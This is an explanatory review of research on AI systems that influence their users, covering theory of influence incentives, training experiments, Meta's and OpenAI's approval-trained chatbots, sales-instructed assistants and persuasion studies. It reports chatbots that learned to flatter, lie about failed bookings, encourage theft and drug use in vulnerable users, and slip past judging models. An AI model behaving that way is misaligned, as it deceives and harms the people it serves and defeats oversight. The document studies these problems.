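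Inaction isn't always the right choice. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates inaction at −100 and the nudge at 100. Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave Diana the same numbers as Bob. Some people who would protect Bob from conspiracy content would still want the trainer to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only people's ratings and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so deciding which of a person's outlooks should count requires something outside the formula.

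### How far ahead the system plans

Shortening the horizon would prevent some kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes twenty replies, training that scores only ten at a time cannot teach the system to do it. A short horizon also gives the system less time to make up the reward it loses by influencing the user, which is why a system trained on real-time reward does not influence Bob when the horizon is only one or two steps.

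A system that maximises approval over a short horizon can miss the damage its influence does later. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that a reader rates an ordinary story 6 and a clickbait story 10, but after falling for clickbait trusts the site less and rates every later story 1. Over one step, clickbait scores higher, by 10 to 6. Over three steps, starting with clickbait scores 12 in total and showing only ordinary stories scores 18, so a system that plans further ahead has a reason to preserve the reader's trust. That reason disappears at the last step, when there are no later ratings to lose. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the best plan is therefore to show ordinary news until the last step and then clickbait.

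YouTube reportedly explored optimising its recommendations over longer time horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn how to make people addicted to it, which takes longer than getting them to click.

Another of their examples combines these effects. Inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. With two to five steps it can, but its total reward would be lower than if it did nothing. Influence is the best policy for horizons of six to fifteen steps, and inaction is better again from sixteen onwards.

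Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about long horizons under real-time reward. It applies to settings with a finite number of states and no element of chance, where a person has two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If some policy earns a higher long-run average rating after the change than any policy could earn without it, then every optimal policy changes the person's outlook, provided the horizon is long enough. Any loss in ratings from making the change is temporary, whereas the higher average continues indefinitely. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is much the same. It gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be.

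### Three possible remedies

One remedy is to make the score independent of any change in the user. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) analyses this with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows from causes to effects to connect the system's decision, the utility that the system maximises and the other variables in the situation. Roughly, a system has a control incentive on a variable if its decision affects its utility through that variable. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility, but such a chain does not prove that the incentive exists, which depends on the details of each link.

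In an example from Carey and colleagues, a social media algorithm selects posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks. Designers can do little about the effect of posts on opinions, so Carey and colleagues propose that changes in opinion should not affect the algorithm's reward. The algorithm would instead earn reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. It would get no extra reward for making the user more extreme and so more likely to click on the next post.

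The prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. A model trained on long browsing histories could reintroduce that effect, because earlier posts had already changed those users' opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on data from users who each saw only one post. They also warn that removing an incentive to control opinions achieves little if the system can benefit from something closely tied to those opinions.

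This remedy amounts to initial reward, with the same weaknesses. It protects Bob if the model of his opinions dates from before he saw the conspiracy content, but locks in his changed opinions if it dates from afterwards. Derek's case is also a problem for the remedy, because his later unhappiness doesn't affect the score. The system therefore has no control incentive on his outlook, but the highest-scoring policy still makes him miserable.

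A second remedy is to ask people which changes they would accept. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A system can do that only if it knows people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they did not, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Diana may well wish she enjoyed exercise, while Bob does not want to believe in conspiracies, so their meta-preferences could supply information that their ratings leave out.

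Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers. The system would have to predict its own effects on people, which is hard. It could also change users' meta-preferences (their preferences about what to prefer) first and then obtain permission honestly. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that nobody knows how easy this would be. Meta-preferences seem more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so even a truthful answer to the request for permission would not always settle whether to show the item.

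A third remedy is Kanwal and Tran's budget on influence, which limits both the total divergence from a baseline and the divergence at each step. In Bob's example, the outcome depends on the size of these limits. In a ten-step version, each step that Bob begins as a believer counts as one unit of divergence, and the total limit is three units. Under real-time reward, the best policy is to do nothing for six steps, convert Bob on the seventh and receive 100 on each of the last three. The total reward is 60 − 100 + 300 = 260, compared with 100 for inaction, and Bob ends up a believer. With a total limit of one unit, conversion would yield only 80, so the system would do nothing. A limit of half a unit per step would rule out converting Bob with certainty, but it would still permit a policy that converted him half the time, because the measure uses averages.

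A budget limits the amount of change regardless of direction, so it would restrict Diana's trainer as much as Bob's recommender. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other conditions. One is that people should endorse what happened in hindsight, but the altered Bob would do so. Their rule against adding to the factual errors behind a person's preferences is more useful here, since it would count against most conspiracy content but not against a nudge to exercise. They do not settle how large the budget should be, which baseline to use or how to measure factual error.

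### Preferences formed in the asking

Each remedy depends on the person already having a preference for the system to respect, and people may often have none until somebody asks. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read about its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the odds were identical. Franklin and colleagues also note that people often do something and only then develop a preference for it.

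If this is right, a chatbot that asks whether a user wants a brief or detailed answer may help create the preference it records. A model of the user's "original opinions" would partly reflect how they were elicited. Asking permission to change a preference would not avoid this problem, since the wording of the request could affect the answer.

How far this goes probably depends on the preference. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when their earlier ones were weak or uncertain. A firm dislike of conspiracy theories may be definite enough to protect, but a view on a tuition policy that someone first considered two minutes ago may not be. The no-action baseline is also still partly usable, because it requires only an estimate of what people would have come to want without the system, not a true preference hidden inside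 them. But if they would never otherwise have considered the question, the estimate might be that they would have no preference.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that each person has one true reward function. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran consider influence unavoidable and often desirable, and point out that schools deliberately teach children to value fairness and tolerance. They think designers should decide which influences to allow and keep them within limits, instead of trying to build a system that doesn't influence its users.

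### From an incentive to a real chatbot

An influence incentive is a property of the best policies for an objective, and training may never find those policies. Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of how people rate things and how their ratings change, which no developer has. They use tiny examples and call for studies with real human data.

A more specific objection applies to chatbots, because in standard training the reward model scores one reply at a time. A plan to make someone more agreeable over several months might need early replies that get less approval so that later ones get more. If no score connects the early replies to the later ones, nothing in training favours the plan. The objection holds for Bob when the system considers only his present outlook and a single step, because the first push loses 100 and nothing makes up for it.

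But people rate a reply after reading it, so a reply that flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out an awkward fact can change the judgement they are about to give. This is the final-reward case with a one-step horizon, in which converting Bob earns 100 immediately. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophantic and deceptive answers may arise this way. Training experiments can test whether models learn to give such answers.

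Repeated retraining can also lead a system to optimise for long-term outcomes, even if it makes only one choice at a time. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose videos one at a time to maximise watch time over the whole session. If a developer deploys such a system, retrains its prediction model on the recorded session lengths and deploys it again, each new prediction reflects the effect of later recommendations too. The system chooses the video with the highest prediction, which improves its policy a little in every round. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this cycle leads to the same policy as long-term planning would, provided the predictions are accurate enough. Real recommenders may fall well short of that, because accurate predictions are hard to obtain, users change and other software filters and reorders the results. A developer who trained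 a chatbot on whether users came back the following week would set up the same kind of cycle.

Training on ratings of single replies does not reward a system for slowly changing its users, but such changes can still happen. Someone whose chatbot flatters them every day may want different things after a year, even if each score covered only one reply. Under Carey and colleagues' definition, this case would involve no control incentive, because the user's later outlook does not affect the score. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, it would involve an influence incentive if every policy that scored best had the same effect on the user.

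## Training experiments: what models learn from users' approval

An incentive to influence users matters in practice only if training produces the behaviour it favours. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by taking ordinary safety-trained chatbots and training them further on ratings from simulated users. Nobody told the chatbots to flatter or deceive, but within a few rounds they were encouraging users to gamble and steal, and lying about failed bookings.

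### Four settings and their simulated users

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A second model wrote well over 100,000 opening situations, and a third played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The chatbot replied once or twice in each conversation.

The researchers trained the chatbot in rounds. From each batch of 160 conversations, they took the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down examples. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation) then made replies like those in the first ten more likely and replies like those in the second ten less likely. The adjusted chatbot held the next batch of conversations, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising. The procedure simulates what happens when a developer repeatedly releases a chatbot, collects ratings and retrains it.

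| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the plan or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | The conversation after trying something harmful and enjoying it | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
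| Political questions | Agreement with their own views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory so nobody would notice.

Action advice comes closest to the theoretical examples of influence, because the chatbot's first message affected what the user did, which in turn affected later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since harmful choices in it reliably lead to good experiences. They call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people's preferences or values. Their chatbots mostly learned to exploit the way users already gave ratings. The experiments therefore show that training on users'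 approval can lead a model to manipulate them, but not that it leads a model to change what they want over time. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this was unstable and produced no more harm than training over shorter ones.

### How a model learns to single out a few users

Many people would give a low rating to a therapist who encouraged their drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded such encouragement, and others who did not. The chatbot received notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

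The highest-scoring chatbot treats gameable users differently from everyone else, however few of them there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a chatbot that cannot tell users apart would lose an average of 4.84 points by encouraging everyone (0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.84). But if the notes make it 90 per cent likely that a user is gameable, encouragement gains an average of 2.2 points (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2). It raises the expected rating whenever that probability is above 62.5 per cent.

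The chatbot can also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of each kind of user, the researchers wrote notes that differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, there were no notes and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups in a single turn but did so easily in two.

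The researchers also gave both groups identical openings, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by the users' replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. In this experiment, adapting during the conversation was enough for the chatbot to target gameable users, but it also led the chatbot to misjudge many users.

When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. One user was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was struggling to stay awake at work. When notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that it would validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy" and told him to take a small dose. It urged him not to when the notes described him as open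 to change. Such reasoning may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and the prompt in this test pressed the chatbot very hard to explain its motives.

### Safety data and judging models

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the chatbot well behaved while it learned from users by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75 per cent of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, although it improved the chatbot's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble the users it had learned to target.

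The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried versions that used a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Judging often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

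Using a judge to screen conversations backfired in booking assistance. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it had access to the failed booking attempt and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user counted as deception. Users may never find out why they were talked out of a trip, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they reached the airport.

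In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

### Larger models and a different training method

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), suggesting that the results were not peculiar to one small model. In a more thorough follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and political settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. They mainly measured how much more harmfully a model treated the gameable users than the others.

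In therapy talk, larger models were less harmful, with a rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. They were more harmful in the other two settings, with correlations of 0.81 for action advice and 0.72 for political questions.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy setting one step at a time. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Larger size clearly protected against harm only when the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability outright and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that care is needed, but are also better at detecting and exploiting messages that seem to be seeking approval.

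Larger models were not necessarily safer for the therapy users. Two models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been through safety training became as harmful as the smallest chatbots. The researchers also could not predict the outcome from a model's initial behaviour. Three models from the same family all started with no difference between the two groups of users, but one ended up worse than smaller models in the family.

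Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the training method explains part of the difference from the earlier work. They used GRPO, which generates several replies to the same message and reinforces the higher-scoring ones, so a model that hardly ever writes a harmful reply has little chance to learn from one. Williams and colleagues instead picked the top ten of 160 conversations, which lets a single harmful reply into the training data if it scores well. How much safety training protects users may therefore depend on how the developer collects and uses ratings.

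The main weakness of both sets of experiments is that the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harm. Williams and colleagues reply that the result holds as long as a small fraction of real people rate this way in some situations. That is plausible, but real ratings are sparser than simulated ones and people give them for many reasons, so such a small group might be harder to detect in a developer's data. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the effect of size changed direction between settings, so the results don't extend easily to today's largest models.

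### What real users reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the approval of real users, measured by the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Users add it to only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the reaction, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the Love score carried.

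Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent. If the starting rate was one in a thousand, the larger increase would be about three extra reactions per 10,000 replies. The chatbot's clearest change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness fell as the weight rose, and scores for safety fell in both versions. This is partly because people seldom give a Love reaction to a refusal, even a justified one. Training that went too far produced a chatbot that kept signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted Love reactions without improving the answers.

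This confirms that real approval can pull a model away from other goals, though a cheerful goodbye is much less harmful than encouraging theft. It doesn't show whether people reward replies that change their minds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question, with three experiments on 2,405 American adults.

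In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with somebody and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. On seven-point scales, participants with the flattering chatbot then rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those with the critical one, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

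They also rated the chatbot's replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions, and trusted its competence and integrity more. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that left people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. The advantage in ratings is modest, but training compares a great many replies and can pick up a small advantage if it is consistent.

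In the other two experiments, about 800 people each imagined themselves in a dispute that users of an online forum had judged to be their fault, and read a single reply that either agreed with the forum or took their side. The effects on how right people felt were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. In one experiment, some participants believed the reply came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but it swayed them just as much.

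The main difficulty is that nobody received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that condemned them, so the gap may be due as much to the condemnation as to the flattery. They found that people often took attempts at neutral replies as mild approval. The ratings are also hard to interpret without a neutral comparison, because people might prefer flattery to condemnation but prefer a tactful challenge to either. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. Participants' messages to the other person do suggest that the effect went beyond their scale ratings, since 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after the critical replies and 50 per cent after the flattering ones.

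Researchers instructed the chatbots in these experiments to flatter users, so the results show how people respond to flattery but not whether training on ratings produces it. Williams and colleagues studied whether it does, but with simulated users. No experiment here trained a chatbot on real people's ratings and then measured whether those people changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI came close to running that experiment by accident, but it didn't measure how its users were affected. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the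 previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In the second and more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

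This is good evidence that user ratings can push a widely used chatbot towards sycophancy, but it does not isolate their effect. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Unlike Meta, which tested the effect of Love reactions this way, OpenAI did not publish a comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the ratings.

OpenAI's release checks did not catch the model's sycophancy, and none of them tested for it. The results of the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. User approval had helped to train the model, so using approval to test it was unlikely to reveal that it had become sycophantic.

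OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which could discourage easy flattery but, according to the theoretical argument about longer horizons, could also reward slower kinds of influence. It also planned to offer users more personalisation, although it acknowledged in its second post that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

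### When a business supplies the goal

A chatbot can also exploit people because the business that deploys it has given it something to sell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 invented situations, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended by default, then added an instruction to the system prompt to steer the customer towards the other one. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

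Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. Nine open models pushed the chosen option in 54 per cent of replies, up from 14 per cent without the instruction. Google's Gemini models did so in 86 to 91 per cent of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed it.

To measure whether assistants exploited vulnerability in particular, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with one stating the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". An assistant can use that as a sales argument too, so they compared how much the instruction increased such use for each message. Suppose the instruction raised the share of replies that used the customer's finances as leverage from 1 to 20 per cent for poor customers and from 1 to 10 per cent for comfortable ones. The targeting effect would be 19 − 9 = 10 percentage points. For the open models, the actual effect was 10.4 points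 for money trouble and 6.7 for emotional distress. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these vulnerabilities. The models did not target people who said they had nobody to talk to, and they exploited people with little knowledge less than well-informed ones.

The goal in these tests came from an instruction, not from training on approval. But the basic instruction specified only which option to promote, and the models used customers' distress without being told to. The source of this tactic is unknown, but it could be sales talk in the text they learned from, training to follow instructions, or partly training on approval. The tactic isn't inevitable, since the instruction increased GPT-5.4-mini's use of money as leverage less for poor customers than for comfortable ones, and in one reply the model advised a customer short of money against the seat selection it was supposed to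 sell. The study involved no real customers, so it measures what assistants wrote, not whether anyone would have taken the voucher.

Deleting a sentence from the system prompt removes an instructed goal, but a learned habit stays in the model wherever a business deploys it. Someone who sees only the conversation may struggle to tell the two apart. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the best were right 83 per cent of the time. It was much harder to tell whether a business had ordered the sales push when the assistant was also instructed to hide its goal. Programs trained only on openly stated goals did little better than chance in these cases. Training them on hidden goals as well helped considerably, but two people who judged 50 of these replies were right only 56 and 66 per cent of the time.

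## Randomised experiments: does knowing the person make a model more persuasive?

In the training experiments, chatbots learned to treat simulated users differently according to notes about them. To test whether such notes help chatbots persuade real people, researchers give the chatbot personal details about a randomly chosen subset of participants. The results seem to conflict. In one often-cited experiment, a model with personal details had 81 per cent higher odds of winning people's agreement, but in the largest experiment, the estimated benefit of such details was less than half a percentage point.

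### GPT-4 against human debaters

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Each side wrote an opening argument, a reply and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In some debates the opponent, human or machine, also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

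The figure of 81.2 per cent compares the odds for GPT-4, when it had these facts, with the odds for human opponents who didn't. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a human opponent had a 25 per cent chance of bringing a participant to a certain level of agreement (odds of 1 to 3), GPT-4 with the facts would have had a chance of about 38 per cent.

This comparison varies both the type of opponent (GPT-4 or a human) and access to personal details, so isolating the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the odds ratio with the details (1.812) by the ratio without them (1.219) gives 1.487, so the details raised GPT-4's own odds by 48.7 per cent.

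The original article called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 2.9 per cent to a gain of 127.6 per cent. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation helped GPT-4. Human opponents did slightly worse with the facts than without them, but that difference could also be due to chance.

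Much of GPT-4's lead over humans came from the human debaters' poor results. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the average changes for its first 820 participants. People who debated a human with no personal details about them moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, while people who debated GPT-4 with those details moved 0.14 points towards it. The movement away from human opponents therefore accounts for more than half of the 0.36-point gap. The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves by writing out their own case before reading the other side's.

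The personal facts also made little visible difference to GPT-4's writing. Measures of its tone, analytical language and pronoun use were much the same with and without the facts. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for tailoring.

### Demographics or personality

Other researchers have matched messages to personality. In four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit the reader's psychological profile outperformed untailored ones, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). Simchon and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT reword political advertisements to suit readers' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits. Salvi and colleagues report that the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

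Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader's demographics gave no advantage. Using more personal attributes, or different ones, did not change this. They suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of narrow demographic groups poorly and so write messages that don't appeal to them.

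Teeny and Matz responded that this result could not show that AI personalisation fails in general. According to *Personalized to Persuade*, they argue that tailoring to a trait should help only if the trait matters to the person. Addressing someone as a nurse, for example, will add little if her job does not affect how she thinks about the issue. They recommend using personality or moral values instead. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their experiment did not settle the question. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and had said in the original article that personalisation might well show an advantage with better models or other methods.

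### The largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether personal data makes a model more persuasive in their British study of 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they randomly varied the model, its training, the persuasive strategy in its prompt and its access to personal data. Because they assigned these features separately, they could use the same conversations for several comparisons and had enough data to measure small effects.

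The experiments used three methods of personalisation. The simplest added the participant's first answer on the attitude scale, and their written explanation of it, to the chatbot's prompt. The second trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with the participant's attitude, their explanation and nine further items, including trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them. The third gave the same data to the reward model that chose each reply from several drafts.

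With all three methods pooled, personalisation made conversations 0.43 percentage points more persuasive (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment. The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 percentage points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Giving the system personal data | 0.43 pp |
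| Using a model trained with ten times as much computation | 1.59 pp |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of openly available models that had only basic chat training | 2.32 pp |
| Doing the same for models that companies had already trained extensively | 0.63 pp |
| Training a model to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | 0.26 pp (not significant) |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 pp |
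| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 pp |

Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 pp to persuasiveness among models that the researchers had given identical chat training, but only 0.32 pp, and possibly zero, among models that companies had trained in their own ways. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although both are probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.50 pp difference in persuasiveness between them presumably came from changes in OpenAI's training.

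The reward model helped weak persuaders most. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 pp to 9 pp, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. For the companies' own models, it added little more than personal data did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. To find the best combination of features, they also used another program to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 pp.

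One of the eight persuasive strategies was moral reframing, a form of tailoring in which the model connects the issue to the participant's core moral values. For example, it might argue for environmental protection by appealing to purity or patriotism if the participant is conservative. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. So did deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the person's views at length before arguing. Both results count against the idea that attention to the individual is what makes a chatbot persuasive. However, moral reframing was tested under difficult conditions, because the personal data did not include a measure of moral values and the model had to infer them from the participant's politics or from what they wrote.

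### Tailored wording and tailored reasons

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared personalisation with a strong generic message more directly. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and one on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial position, in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person's survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that uses questions to lead people to their own reasons for change. Two control groups received no persuasion.

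Most versions changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message and the six-turn argument had about the same effect as the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Participants' willingness to vote for a candidate with the recommended position followed a similar pattern. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 percentage points, so they could have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

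Argyle and colleagues also converted each of GPT-4's messages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When plotted, the generic and tailored messages formed separate groups. But when the researchers reduced each message to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the groups largely overlapped. GPT-4 had given people much the same reasons in different words. The researchers intended this so that they could study presentation without changing the argument, but it limits the result, because a persuader who knows that a voter worries about hospital waiting times could also choose a different argument.

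### When tailoring helped and when it backfired

Four papers published in 2026 tested personalisation outside Western party politics. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), Americans read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. They could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to somebody quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

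In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for wrongly tailored ones. The difference between correctly tailored and generic posts was about a quarter of a cent.

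GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the gain in the second cannot be due to better tailoring by the model. Behavioural science students and graduates wrote the human posts in the first experiment. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote them, addressing people like themselves and competing for a prize. That may have improved the human posts, or the difference between the experiments may be chance. Participants also saw all six posts on one page and divided a fixed sum between them, so a tailored post could gain money by taking it from the others. The experiments therefore cannot show whether tailoring makes people more generous overall.

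In the second experiment, wrong tailoring lowered the persuasiveness ratings of GPT-4.5's posts more than those of human posts. Readers rated the model's wrongly tailored posts 4.55 out of 7 and its generic posts 4.94, while the ratings of human posts barely differed. Perhaps the model relied more heavily on the profile, which made its mistakes easier to notice. A real system will make some of these mistakes, because it often has to guess people's traits or use outdated records.

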